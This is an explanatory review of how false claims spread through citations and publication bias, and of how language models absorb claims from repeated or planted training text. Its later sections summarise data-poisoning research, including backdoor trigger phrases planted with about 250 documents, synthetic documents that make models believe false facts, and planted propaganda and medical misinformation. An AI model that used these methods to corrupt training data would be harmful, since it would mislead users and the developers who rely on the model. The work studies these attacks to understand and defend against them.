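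Treasure and others then ran a randomized trial. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy in Colorectal Cancer* (2020), by Milosevic, Edwards and colleagues, reports that an estimated 30% of the patients assigned to no surgery survived five years, compared with 36% of those assigned to surgery. Median survival was 3.8 years without surgery and 3.5 years with it. The trial had only 93 patients and stopped early, so it can't exclude a moderate benefit or harm. Even so, the uncertainty range for five-year survival without surgery was 15 to 46%, well above the assumed figure of less than 5%. Macbeth and Fallowfield (2020), in *Reply to 'Comment on "The myth of pulmonary metastasectomy"'*, write that many reports and reviews still gave that figure without valid evidence. The trial team believes that recruitment was poor because doctors were already convinced that the operation saved lives.

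A citation network can therefore show that a claim rests on little evidence, but only new data can show whether the claim is wrong. The same is true of training text. A corpus containing the irrigation papers would have thousands of sentences stating the 70% figure and very few measurements, and it would look much the same if the correct figure were 50%.

### When authors cite a critique as support

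*Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking* (Letrud and Hernes, 2019) examined what happened to three critiques of the Hawthorne effect, a term that usually means people change their behaviour when they know someone is observing them. The term comes from studies of workers at Western Electric's Hawthorne plant in the 1920s and 1930s, where output supposedly rose whether managers made the lighting brighter or dimmer. Two of the critiques argue that the original studies gave little or no evidence of such an effect. The third, a statistical reanalysis by Franke and Kaul, endorses earlier criticism of the idea.

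Letrud and Hernes read 613 articles that cited the critiques. Of these, 468 affirmed the effect, 105 were neutral and 40 rejected it.

| Critique | Affirmed the effect | Neutral | Rejected it | Cited the critique as support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franke and Kaul, 1978 | 197 | 63 | 17 | 189 |
| Jones, 1992 | 103 | 19 | 18 | 60 |
| Wickström and Bendix, 2000 | 168 | 23 | 5 | 155 |

The last column counts citation diversions, which make up 404 of the 468 affirming articles, or 86%. These articles cited the critiques as support for the claim instead of arguing against them. Letrud and Hernes think this happened mainly because the authors had not read or understood the critiques.

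The definition of diversion is broad. Most of the articles counted as diversion cite a critique while discussing how to keep the Hawthorne effect out of their own study. The count of affirming articles is also broad. It includes a few that correctly cite a critique as critical of the effect but then treat the effect as real when describing their methods or results. An article that affirms the effect also isn't necessarily wrong about human behaviour, because people may well behave differently under observation even if the Hawthorne studies failed to show it.

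The count mostly misses readers whom the critiques persuaded. Researchers who stop believing in the effect usually have no reason to mention it, while those who still believe in it may bring it up in every methods section. Letrud and Hernes concede that the persuaded readers could be the majority. They also suggest that the critiques may have increased the number of articles affirming the effect, but they had no comparison group. Many of the researchers who affirmed the effect might have done so anyway and cited something else.

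Silent readers don't affect what someone learns about the subject from the published text. Among the 508 citing articles that took a side, affirmations outnumber rejections by nearly twelve to one. The critiques are also in the literature, but each appears only once, alongside articles that misreport it.

### A model of how false claims gain acceptance

A false claim can become accepted as fact even when every paper is honest and every reader is careful, if enough negative results stay unpublished. Nissen, Magidson and colleagues show this with a mathematical model in *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (2016).

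In the model, researchers test one claim again and again. Each test either supports the claim (a positive result) or fails to support it (a negative result). If the claim is false, a test still comes out positive with probability $\alpha$. If the claim is true, a test comes out negative with probability $\beta$. Readers start with some belief $q_0$ that the claim is true and update it after each published result. After $k$ published results, of which $y$ are positive, their belief $q_k$ satisfies

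$$\ln\frac{q_k}{1-q_k} = \ln\frac{q_0}{1-q_0} + y\ln\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha} + (k-y)\ln\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}$$

The left side is the logarithm of the odds that the claim is true. Each positive result raises it by a fixed amount, and each negative result lowers it by another. Testing stops when belief gets close enough to 1 for the community to accept the claim as fact, or close enough to 0 for the community to reject it.

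Suppose that $\alpha$ is 0.05, $\beta$ is 0.4 and readers begin at even odds. A positive result multiplies the odds by $0.6/0.05 = 12$, and a negative one multiplies them by $0.4/0.95 \approx 0.42$. If the claim is false and researchers test it 20 times, on average they get one positive result, by chance, and 19 negative ones. If they publish all 20, the odds fall to less than one in a million.

If 20 tests of a claim yield one positive result, and researchers publish every positive result but only a tenth of the negative ones, readers see one positive and about two negatives. If a positive result multiplies the odds by 12 and a negative one by 0.42, the odds become $12 \times 0.42 \times 0.42 \approx 2.1$, so belief rises from 50% to 68%, although 19 of the 20 tests went against the claim. After three such rounds, nine papers have been published and belief exceeds 90%. After ten rounds,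 with 30 papers published and 170 negative results unpublished, belief exceeds 99.9%.

The readers make no mistake in their arithmetic. They see a claim that succeeds in a third of its published tests and know that a false claim should succeed in only one test in twenty. They go wrong because they assume that the published tests are all the tests. In general, a false claim produces a published positive with probability

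$$\omega_F = \frac{\alpha\rho_1}{\alpha\rho_1 + (1-\alpha)\rho_0}$$

where $\rho_1$ and $\rho_0$ are the probabilities that researchers publish a positive and a negative result. With $\rho_1 = 1$ and $\rho_0 = 0.1$, this comes to 0.34, almost seven times the true rate of 0.05.

At these error rates, the average published result increases belief in a false claim whenever $\rho_0$ is below about 0.15. Even above that level, some false claims become accepted by chance. In simulations by Nissen and colleagues with the same error rates and a 99.9% standard for acceptance, a false claim was likely to become accepted unless negative results were at least 20% as likely to be published as positive ones. Real rates can be lower, as in an analysis Nissen and colleagues cite of antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. Of 38 positive trials, 37 were published as positive.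 Of 24 negative trials, three were published as negative and five were rewritten and published as positive.

Demanding stronger evidence doesn't solve the problem. If published results support the wrong conclusion on average, a higher standard only means that the community needs more papers to reach it. Questionable research practices worsen the problem by raising the actual false positive rate above the 5% that readers assume. The community is much less likely to be wrong about true claims, because the bias in the model favours positive results.

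Negative results may become easier to publish once a claim is widely accepted, because they are then surprising. When Nissen and colleagues let $\rho_0$, the probability that a negative result is published, rise with belief in the claim, far fewer false claims became fact in their model. As an example, they cite a hypothesis in evolutionary ecology that linked body symmetry to mating success. The first papers all reported strong effects, and negative findings became more common as the hypothesis grew established.

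The model depends on several simplifications. It treats one claim in isolation, whereas real claims are connected, so a false one may eventually conflict with other findings and attract scrutiny. It gives every test the same error rates and assumes that readers know those rates but are unaware of the publication bias. It also assumes that testing continues until the community accepts or rejects the claim, but real researchers often lose interest before then.

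The model also leaves out citation. Its readers see every published result and count each one once. In Greenberg's case the negative results were published, but someone who relied on the reviews would never have seen them, so the effect was the same as if they had not been published. A reader who instead counted hundreds of copied statements as separate findings could become certain after a single false positive. A language model in pretraining is closer to that reader, because its loss counts every sentence that states the claim, whether or not an experiment supports it.

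Nissen and colleagues limit their conclusions to small facts that a field settles with one or two dozen studies. They exclude claims such as the link between smoking and cancer, which rest on an enormous body of research and have survived well-funded efforts to find fault with them.

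## How many times must a model read a claim before it repeats it?

The number of times a language model must read a claim before repeating it depends on the model, on how the documents word the claim, and on when in training the model reads them. Models recall some facts that appear in a handful of documents and miss others that appear in thousands. The number also depends on what counts as repeating, because a model can recite a sentence and still fail a question about it.

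### Early counts of documents and copies

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) compared models' accuracy on trivia questions with the number of relevant documents in their training text. A document counted as relevant if it mentioned both the subject of the question and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about Dante's birthplace. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were ten relevant documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000.

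Questions about rare facts don't seem to be harder in themselves, since people who could consult the relevant article did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell significantly on the questions that had lost many documents, which suggests that training on those documents had raised accuracy.

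The counts overstate how often a model read each fact. When the researchers checked one relevant document for each of 300 questions, only a third of the documents contained enough information to answer the question. So perhaps only three or four of every ten relevant documents state the fact.

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, gave GPT-Neo models the start of passages from the models' own training text and checked whether they reproduced the next 50 tokens word for word. The share of passages reproduced rose with the logarithm of the number of copies, so going from 5 copies to 50 added about as much as going from 50 to 500. Models rarely reproduced passages that appeared only a few times. The share also rose with the length of the prompt. On a sample with many duplicated passages, the largest model reproduced 33% after a prompt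 of 50 tokens and 65% after 450.

A model can sometimes guess text it has never read, so later work is more careful about what counts as memorized. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) reports that the model OLMo 2 32B reproduces 10-token endings of Wikipedia passages outside its training text about 24% as often as endings it trained on. The 50-token endings that Carlini and colleagues used are much harder to guess. A GPT-2 model trained on different text completed about 6% of them, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%.

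### What happens between readings

*How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2024) followed individual claims through training, which neither of the studies above could do. The researchers resumed the pretraining of OLMo-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, and added passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars. The model read some passages ten times, 100 training steps apart, others in ten different paraphrases, and others only once. The researchers tracked the log-probability the model gave to key phrases from each passage.

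Each reading raised the log-probability almost immediately, and the gain then faded until the next reading. If $R(t)$ is the fraction of the gain that remains $t$ steps after its peak, then

$$R(t_2) - R(t_1) \approx -a\log\frac{t_2}{t_1}$$

where $a$ is a constant that measures the speed of forgetting. The model loses about as much between steps 100 and 200 as it does between steps 1,000 and 2,000. Partway through pretraining, $a$ was 0.25 for exact copies and 0.21 for paraphrases when the test repeated a sentence from the passage.

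If a claim appears too rarely, the model loses what it gained from one reading before the next, and nothing accumulates. Chang and colleagues use the term "learnability threshold" for the longest interval between readings at which a model can still learn a claim, and they suggest that this threshold explains why models miss rare facts. They estimated it by extending their fitted lines and concede that it probably varies from fact to fact. If they are right, ten wrong pages that a model reads in quick succession could affect it more than ten spread across months of training.

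### Recall rises gradually with frequency

*Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) gives the clearest count of exposures. It describes models of 360 million parameters pretrained on text with invented facts added. These facts appeared nowhere else, so the researchers knew exactly how often the models saw each one. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose quickly up to about 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000. Studies of natural text suggest slower learning, possibly because they count documents that mention a subject and an answer even if they don't state the fact that connects them.

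In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) trained eight models of 172 to 432 million parameters on the same Wikipedia text. For each fact, they counted the sentences that named both its subject and its answer, then tested whether the models preferred the right answer to the alternatives. The models scored 26 to 33% on facts with fewer than 1,024 such sentences and 79 to 89% on more frequent facts.

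That large difference does not mean that learning suddenly begins at 1,024. Christoph and colleagues modelled the probability of a correct answer as a smooth function of the number of sentences, $x$:

$$F(x) = 1 - \left(L_0 + \frac{x_0}{(1+x)^{\alpha}}\right)$$

$L_0$ allows for unavoidable errors, $x_0$ sets the error rate for facts with no matching sentences, and a larger $\alpha$ means faster learning. The best fit had $L_0 = 0$ and $x_0 = 0.88$, so a model gets 12% right with no matching sentences, through guesses and indirect evidence. For the model with the highest $\alpha$, 0.120, the curve gives an accuracy of 34% after 10 sentences, 49% after 100 and 62% after 1,000. For the model with the lowest $\alpha$, 0.084, it gives 28%, 40% and 51%. The curve is well below the models' actual accuracy on the most frequent facts, so it describes the gradual rise better than it describes accuracy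 on those facts.

In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a similar rise in OLMo-7B across 12 languages. They tested 1,197 facts at many points in pretraining and counted the documents in which each fact's subject and answer appeared together. The correlation between the logarithm of this count and the probability of recall was weak after 10,000 steps, strong after 30,000, and 0.93 after 400,000.

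They then looked for the document count that best separated the facts OLMo recalled from those it missed in each language. This cut-off was 108 for English, 12 for Spanish and 3,485 for Arabic. The cut-offs don't measure how many times a model must read a fact, because the Spanish one sorted only 60% of facts correctly and OLMo recalled 209 facts that fell below the Arabic one. Liu and colleagues attribute much of this to transfer from English, especially for facts about named entities. A model that has learned from English text that Paris is the capital of France needs little Spanish text to give the same answer in Spanish.

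Models can also lose facts that they read often. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) wanted to know which entities a model had read about at every training step. They labelled the people, places and things in English Wikipedia, including mentions such as "the team" or "he", and pretrained models on the labelled text. They tested a model with one billion parameters every 20,000 steps and compared its answers with the passages it had read between tests.

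The model learned frequent facts more often than rare ones, but it also forgot them more often. It newly learned 8% of the facts that appeared in 1 to 10 passages and forgot 5.2% of those that appeared in more than 1,000. It may have guessed some of the rare facts, since a fact counted as learned if the model answered a single question about it correctly. Even so, the results don't fit a simple threshold below which a model learns nothing and above which it never forgets.

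### Reciting a sentence and using a fact

Users rarely ask a model to recite a sentence from its training text, so a learned error matters most when the model can apply it to new questions. Training on exact copies of a claim is a poor way to teach a model to do this.

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught invented facts to open Qwen3 models with four and eight billion parameters by finetuning them, which means training them further after pretraining. One fact was that the metal Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. Some models read a single statement of the fact repeatedly in two fixed formats. Others read 24 varied examples, which were rewordings of the fact, questions and answers about it, consequences of it, or contrasts with common knowledge.

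The researchers then asked new questions, such as whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Lenient grading accepted any answer that included the fact, while strict grading required the right conclusion, in this case that the vessel would melt. Models that had read the repeated statement scored 26 to 28 percentage points lower under strict grading than under lenient. For models that had read varied examples, the gap was 3 to 4 points. Extending the repetition from 24 training steps to 192 did not consistently improve scores on questions that required using the fact.

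Varied wording alone was enough to make the fact much more usable. Some of the earlier varied examples also gave the model practice at the reasoning in the test, so O'Neill and colleagues ran a check with 24 examples that only restated the fact or asked for it. The gap still shrank from 27.4 to 5.4 points.

O'Neill and colleagues also taught the smaller model twenty facts one after another. Afterward, under strict grading, it correctly answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen facts if they had been taught as repeated statements, and 46% if they had been taught with varied examples. A further experiment showed that forgetting depended on the form of the later training. After ten more facts taught as repeated statements, the model correctly answered 8 to 9% of questions about an earlier fact, regardless of how it had first learned that fact, compared with 44 to 48% after ten taught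 with varied examples. O'Neill and colleagues note that repeating one sentence changes the model's parameters more than training on varied examples for the same number of steps, which may account for some of the extra forgetting.

A model that no longer states a claim may still give it more probability than it did before training. In 54 cases, a model taught a fact through repeated statements later failed every question about it, but kept a median of 69% of the original rise in the statement's log-probability. About 69% of the wrong answers included material from a fact the model had learned later. The study doesn't show that anyone could recover the forgotten facts.

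*FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan et al., 2025) found the same divide with more realistic text. It distinguishes verbatim memorization, in which a model can reproduce a training text exactly, from factual memorization, in which it can answer questions about the content. The researchers generated documents about invented events in five styles, including news articles, encyclopedia entries and blog posts, as well as bare fact sheets listing the people, places and details of each event. They then continued training open Llama and Gemma models on ordinary web text with 5% of this material mixed in.

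The models memorized the fact sheets almost at once. But in a Llama model with eight billion parameters, fact sheets improved accuracy least on multiple-choice questions about the events, and varied documents improved it most.

Format may not be the only reason. There were far fewer fact sheets than documents, so the model read each sheet more often. Scores also rose almost as much on questions about events missing from the training documents as on questions about events included in them, so some of the improvement probably came from familiarity with the style of the invented stories and not from learning particular facts.

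### Why paraphrases teach more than copies

The pretraining loss is a likely explanation. When a model reads the same sentence repeatedly, it can predict the answer by memorizing the exact words before it. When the wording varies, the versions may have little in common except the link between the subject and the answer. Learning that link lowers the loss on all of them, including versions the model hasn't read yet.

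Exact copies of a claim also lose their effect sooner than paraphrases do. Training pushes up the answer token's score in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. Suppose a model has memorized "The Arden bridge opened in 1931" and gives 1931 a probability of 0.99 in that sentence, but only 0.2 after "Traffic first crossed the Arden bridge in". The push from training on the second sentence is then 80 times as strong as the push from another copy of the first (0.8 versus 0.01).

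The evidence mostly supports this account. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which finetuned models could recall facts only if those facts had appeared in several different templates during pretraining. More varied paraphrases improved recall further.

Paraphrase has a smaller advantage in some settings. In the experiment by Chang and colleagues, exact copies produced larger gains at first than paraphrases, even when the test used new wording. Those gains faded faster, and the two methods had reached a similar level by the end of the measurements. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) reports that paraphrasing helps beyond plain repetition, but less so as batches (the sets of texts a model processes before each parameter update) get larger. O'Neill and colleagues updated their models after every example, whereas OLMo's developers used batches of 2,048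 sequences, so paraphrase may matter less in pretraining than the Zorvathine experiments suggest.

Training text can also vary by presenting the same knowledge from complementary angles. With the total amount of text held fixed, *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* found larger gains from these "auxiliary views" than from rewording.

Models absorb an error especially easily when people repeat it in their own words. For example, thousands of papers give irrigation's share of water withdrawals as 70%, mostly in different sentences and different arguments. Deduplication would leave nearly all of these papers in the corpus, and their variety would help a model learn the figure as a fact it can use.

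### How many documents make a model accept a false fact?

Training a model to accept a false claim often means overriding something it has already learned. Researchers study this with synthetic document finetuning. They generate many documents that all treat a chosen claim as true, then train a finished model on them. *Believe It or Not* (2025) tested several false claims with 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. Models typically began to accept the claims somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about one to five million tokens. With 10,000 documents, they accepted the more plausible claims to a high degree. Claims that contradicted well-known facts needed more documents.

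The researchers also reduced the number of different documents while keeping the number of training steps fixed, so the model read each document more often. This did little to weaken the model's belief in plausible claims. But for one highly implausible claim, the belief score on open-ended questions fell from 80% with 40,000 different documents to 50% with 2,000. Repetition could replace variety when the claim was plausible, at least while there were still many different documents.

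*Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) uses much smaller document counts, but for a different purpose. Sutradhar and Roger wanted a single model that would believe any false fact placed in a marked part of its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on 40 false facts, with 1, 10, 100 or 500 documents about each. They then put 80 other false facts in the prompt and counted the responses that acted on them.

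| Documents per training fact | None (original model) | 1 | 10 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on the fact in the prompt | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Acts on it without citing the prompt | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.32 |

The paper's text gives the belief rate as 0.08 with one document per fact, 0.28 with 100 and 0.32 with 500. The 0.08 appears to be a mistake, because the paper's table lists that rate for the original model and 0.21 for the model trained on one document per fact. The table is probably right, since another test in the paper found a similar rate, 0.09, for the original model.

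More than half of the total increase came with the first document per fact, and Sutradhar and Roger saw little benefit beyond 100. But the model never trained on documents about the 80 test facts. It learned a general habit of accepting what was in the marked part of the prompt. That habit grew stronger with more training facts; at 100 documents per fact, the belief rate on simple questions rose from 0.65 with 100 training facts to 0.86 with 10,000. None of these figures measures how many web pages must contain a claim before a model believes it.

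### Why the counts don't transfer

Larger models generally learn more from each reading. Chang and colleagues found larger gains per reading in a seven-billion-parameter model than in a one-billion-parameter one. But findings conflict on which facts larger models learn better. Christoph and colleagues found that larger models did better on facts with fewer than 1,024 matching sentences and showed no clear advantage above that. Gottesman and colleagues found that size helped with facts that appeared in at least 100 passages and made little difference for rarer ones. The conflict may come from the tests. Christoph and colleagues had models choose between possible answers, for which a faint association can be enough, while Gottesman and colleagues had them complete a sentence.

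The number of readings needed also depends on when they occur. In the *LMEnt* experiments, the model learned the highest percentage of new facts in the last 20,000 training steps, although the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was lowest then. Chang and colleagues found that the gain from a single reading did not grow as pretraining went on. When they made batches 16 times smaller, each reading had a larger immediate effect, but the estimated time to complete forgetting was dozens of times shorter. Whether a model remembers a claim it has read ten times could therefore depend on the training run.

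The number of times a model must read a claim also depends on wording, even when every document is about the right subject. Among the facts it read most often, Gottesman and colleagues' model did better on those whose passages named both the subject and the answer outright. Passages that used a pronoun or a description instead seemed to help less. A page that says "it opened in 1913" three paragraphs after naming the bridge may do less to spread the wrong date than one that puts the name and the year together.

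Counts from finetuning are especially hard to apply to pretraining. In finetuning, researchers can make a false claim the subject of most or all of the new text, and they usually test the model soon afterwards. In pretraining, the same documents would be scattered among billions of others, and the model would have time to forget between readings. On the other hand, a finetuned model starts with beliefs that the new documents must overcome, while a model early in pretraining may have learned nothing about the subject. The well-known figure of 250 documents, from research on corrupted training data, is for teaching a model to respond to a hidden trigger phrase, not to believe a false statement.

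Many of the pretraining counts also come from invented facts that no other document contradicted, so they are a better guide to how quickly a model can learn an obscure error than a disputed one.

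## Does the number of wrong documents matter, or their share of the corpus?

As training corpora grow, the effect of an old error depends on whether a model responds to the number of wrong documents or to their share. Suppose ten pages give the wrong opening date for a bridge, and developers train their next model on a corpus ten times as large, with no new pages that repeat the mistake. The ten pages will mislead the new model as much as the old one if their number matters, but much less if their share does. If wrong pages instead multiply as fast as the rest of the corpus, the error will get worse if the number matters and stay the same if the share does.

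"Share" can also mean either a share of the whole corpus or a share of the documents that address the claim. For an obscure subject like the bridge, wrong documents can be a tiny share of the corpus but close to 100% of the documents that address the claim.

### 250 documents in corpora of different sizes

Much of the evidence comes from research on data poisoning, in which someone plants text in a corpus to change how a model behaves. Early experiments fixed the planted text's share of the corpus. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models of about 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them planted. Some of the planted text taught false comparisons, such as that California is larger than Texas. The effect persisted after the further training that turns a model into a chatbot. But every model trained on the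 same amount of text, so 0.1% was always 100 million tokens, and the experiment could not show whether the share or the amount mattered.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, separated the effect of the number of planted documents from that of their share of the corpus. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so larger models had larger corpora. They also trained the two smallest models on half and on twice that amount. Each corpus contained 100, 250 or 500 planted documents, intended to make the model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. They ran each combination three times, producing 72 models.

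The attack worked at every size with 250 documents and failed with 100. The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so for the largest model, which read 260 billion tokens, 250 of them made up

$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.0000016 = 0.00016\%$$

of the corpus. For the smallest model, which read 12 billion tokens, the same 250 documents made up 0.0035%. That share is about 22 times as large, yet the effect was similar.

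Larger models learn more from each document, which could have hidden the effect of dilution. Comparisons at a fixed model size make this less likely. The attack affected each of the two smaller models about equally whether it was trained on half the normal amount of text, the normal amount, or twice as much. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned a model with eight billion parameters on mixtures of planted and clean examples. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many planted examples the attack needed.

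In a 6.9-billion-parameter model, the attack needed more planted documents when researchers put many of them in the same batch. They suspect that the number of separate parameter updates also matters. When they continued training on clean text alone, the effect weakened slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. Chang and colleagues found the same pattern when models forgot invented facts. The planted behaviour was gone after post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant.

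These corpora were small by current standards. Olmo 3 trained on about 23 times as much text as the largest model here, and nobody has shown that 250 documents would still be enough at that scale.

### Why a trigger phrase differs from a fact

The other 260 billion tokens of clean text contained no different continuation for the trigger phrase, so more clean text could not counteract what the model learned from the planted documents. For most facts, the corpus does contain competing text. For example, a page that gives Marseille as the capital of France competes with every page that gives Paris.

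This could matter because the pretraining loss rewards frequency matching. If $n$ documents give the wrong version of a claim and $m$ give the right one, the loss is lowest when the model gives the wrong version the probability

$$q = \frac{n}{n+m}$$

The number of unrelated documents does not appear in the formula. If no document in the corpus gives a rival version of a claim, the claim is uncontested ($m = 0$) and the best value of $q$ is 1, however large the rest of the corpus. If the claim is contested ($m > 0$), the best value of $q$ depends on the ratio of wrong documents to right ones. If the corpus then grows by a factor of $k$, and the number of right documents grows in proportion while the number of wrong ones stays the same, the best value of $q$ falls to $n/(n+km)$.

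| Wrong documents | Right documents | Best $q$ | Best $q$ with ten times as many right documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 10 | 50% | 9% |
| 10 | 90 | 10% | 1% |

The distinction between contested and uncontested claims is an inference from the loss, and Souly and colleagues did not test it. It also ignores how hard a claim is to learn. According to the formula, a single uncontested document should make a model fully confident in its claim, but 100 planted documents failed. For an uncontested claim, then, the number of documents may determine whether the model learns it. For a contested claim, there must be enough wrong documents for the model to learn the wrong version, and the ratio of wrong to right documents then affects how likely the model is to give that version rather than the right one.

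This would help explain why the finetuned models in *Believe It or Not* needed thousands of documents to accept a false claim, and more when the claim contradicted a well-known fact. The formula applies equally to true and false claims, which is consistent with Krestnikov's finding that models did not filter out a single consistent false rule when it appeared as often as the correct one.

Many real errors are contested, but only weakly. Among the articles that cited critiques of the Hawthorne effect and took a side, 468 affirmed the effect and 40 rejected it. A model that matched those frequencies would give the affirming version a probability of 92%.

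### Tests with contested claims

Churina and colleagues continued the pretraining of Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, only on statements about 52 subjects, such as the capital of France and the atomic number of gold. They directly varied the share of false statements, using 10, 50, 90 or 100% in different runs. All the false statements about a subject gave the same wrong answer.

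| False share of the statements | False answers afterwards |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | More than 55%, up to about 64% |

According to the paper's abstract, more than 55% of answers became false when the share of false documents was 50 to 100%, but the detailed results show this only at 90 and 100%.

Typically, 25 to 35% of answers were ambiguous. If 30% were ambiguous in every run, false answers made up about 10% of the clear answers at a false share of 10%, about 43% at 50%, and roughly 80 to 90% at the two highest shares. These rough estimates are close to frequency matching. Some of the false answers at the lowest share may be mistakes the models would have made anyway.

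The experiment does not fully separate the effect of the false statements' share from the effect of their number. Every run had the same total number of statements, so raising the false share from 10% to 50% also meant five times as many false statements. If the researchers spread the statements evenly across subjects, the training settings imply about 920 per subject, or about 90 false and 830 true in the 10% runs. By comparison, O'Neill and colleagues taught a model an invented fact with only 24 varied examples. The 90 false statements had so little effect that the true ones probably counteracted them, but the models had also learned the right answers in pretraining, which may also explain the result.

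That earlier learning did not protect the models for long. They must have read many correct statements about Paris before the experiment, yet in the all-false runs fewer than a thousand false statements per subject were enough to make most answers false. Common facts even shifted more than specialized ones. When a model trains on new text in a separate stage, the recent text counts for more, so the ratio of false to true statements over its whole training history does not determine its answers. In ordinary pretraining, where right and wrong pages are mixed together, the order should matter less.

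Another way to test the inference is to teach a model a false claim and then compare the effects of unrelated text and true statements. Tian and Rizoiu did this in *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026), using false capitals such as Berlin for France. In one experiment, after teaching the false capitals, they trained the models for 2,048 updates on text that did not mention those countries. The models gave the false capital on 121 of 165 prompts before this training and on 146 after it. In earlier experiments with four model families, false answers also survived training on unrelated text, while true statements suppressed them.

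The increase from 121 to 146 is hard to explain, and it differs from the slow fading that Souly and colleagues saw. But the contrast between unrelated and true text is what the inference predicts. That contrast is less direct evidence about a corpus that mixes all three kinds of text from the start.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, mixed planted text into pretraining from the start. The text favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna, and made up 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of the tokens. The models had 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters and were trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so a 0.1% share came to about 2.6 million planted tokens for the smallest model and about 52 million for the largest.

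The planted text shifted the models' preferences by roughly the same amount at every size, especially at the higher shares. If only the amount of planted text mattered, 20 times as much should have had a stronger effect, unless the effect was already near its maximum. The planted text competed with a great deal of other writing about these companies, and in that case the formula predicts a constant effect at a constant share. But a preference between two companies has no right answer, unlike a question of fact. Later training to follow instructions also weakened the effect, leaving about 40% of it in the smallest model and less than 15% in the model with 709 million parameters.

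### Uncontested facts that models failed to learn

The inference is weaker for uncontested facts. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, pretrained models on a mixture of ordinary web text and invented biographies. Each biography gave five facts about a made-up person, such as a birth date and an employer, and the web text was unlikely to contradict them. If all that mattered was how many times a model read a fact, it should have learned these facts eventually, even if they made up a small part of the corpus.

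A model with 410 million parameters learned about 80% of the facts in a set of biographies when the biographies made up 40% of its training text. When they made up 20%, it learned almost none, even with four times as much training. Each biography had by then appeared about 200 times, roughly twice as often as in the 40% run. A model with 70 million parameters also learned almost nothing at a 20% share, even after each biography had appeared about 3,000 times.

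Gu and colleagues explain this by the limited capacity of a model. Storing a fact uses capacity that could otherwise improve the model's predictions of web text. To lower the total loss as much as possible, the model should store only facts that come up often enough to be worth the space. In their theory, the lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact is

$$f_{\mathrm{thres}} \propto \frac{1}{M^{\alpha+1}}$$

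where $M$ is the size of the model and $\alpha$ describes how quickly the loss on web text falls as models grow. They predicted an exponent of about 1.28 and measured 1.15.

This formula can be reconciled with a nearly constant number of documents. The number of times a model reads a fact is the fact's frequency multiplied by the length of the corpus. If developers lengthen the corpus in proportion to the model's size, the number of readings required changes as

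$$M^{-1.15} \times M = M^{-0.15}$$

A model 22 times as large could then learn a fact whose share of the corpus was 35 times smaller, but it would need to read the fact only about 37% fewer times. Someone comparing models of different sizes could easily conclude that the share was irrelevant, even though it set the threshold for each model. This is an inference from the measured exponent, and Gu and colleagues do not apply it to planted documents.

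The two studies still seem to disagree about models of a fixed size. According to the capacity theory, adding enough unrelated text should push a fact below the threshold, but Souly and colleagues doubled the amount of text and saw little change. Their planted documents may have been far above the threshold. When the attack worked, the planted documents made up at least 0.00016% of the corpus. In the failed run with the 70-million-parameter model, each biography made up about 0.00006%. The threshold should also be much lower for the larger models that Souly and colleagues used. If that is the explanation, a small model trained on a very large corpus could still fail to learn an uncontested error that appears on a few pages. Models may also learn a trigger for gibberish more easily than a person's employer.

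### Medical misinformation at 0.001% of the text

AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary from a US government health agency, describes an experiment in which Alber and colleagues planted false medical information in a popular training dataset. The false text made up 0.001% of the training data and increased harmful completions by 4.8%, according to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review of medical uses of language models. Tian and Rizoiu note that clinicians judged the harm without knowing which model had written each passage, and that Alber and colleagues compared the results with those of unpoisoned models.

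The 4.8% increase is measurable but modest. It doesn't support the much stronger claim in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* that such a small amount of misinformation makes the entire training set likely to propagate errors.

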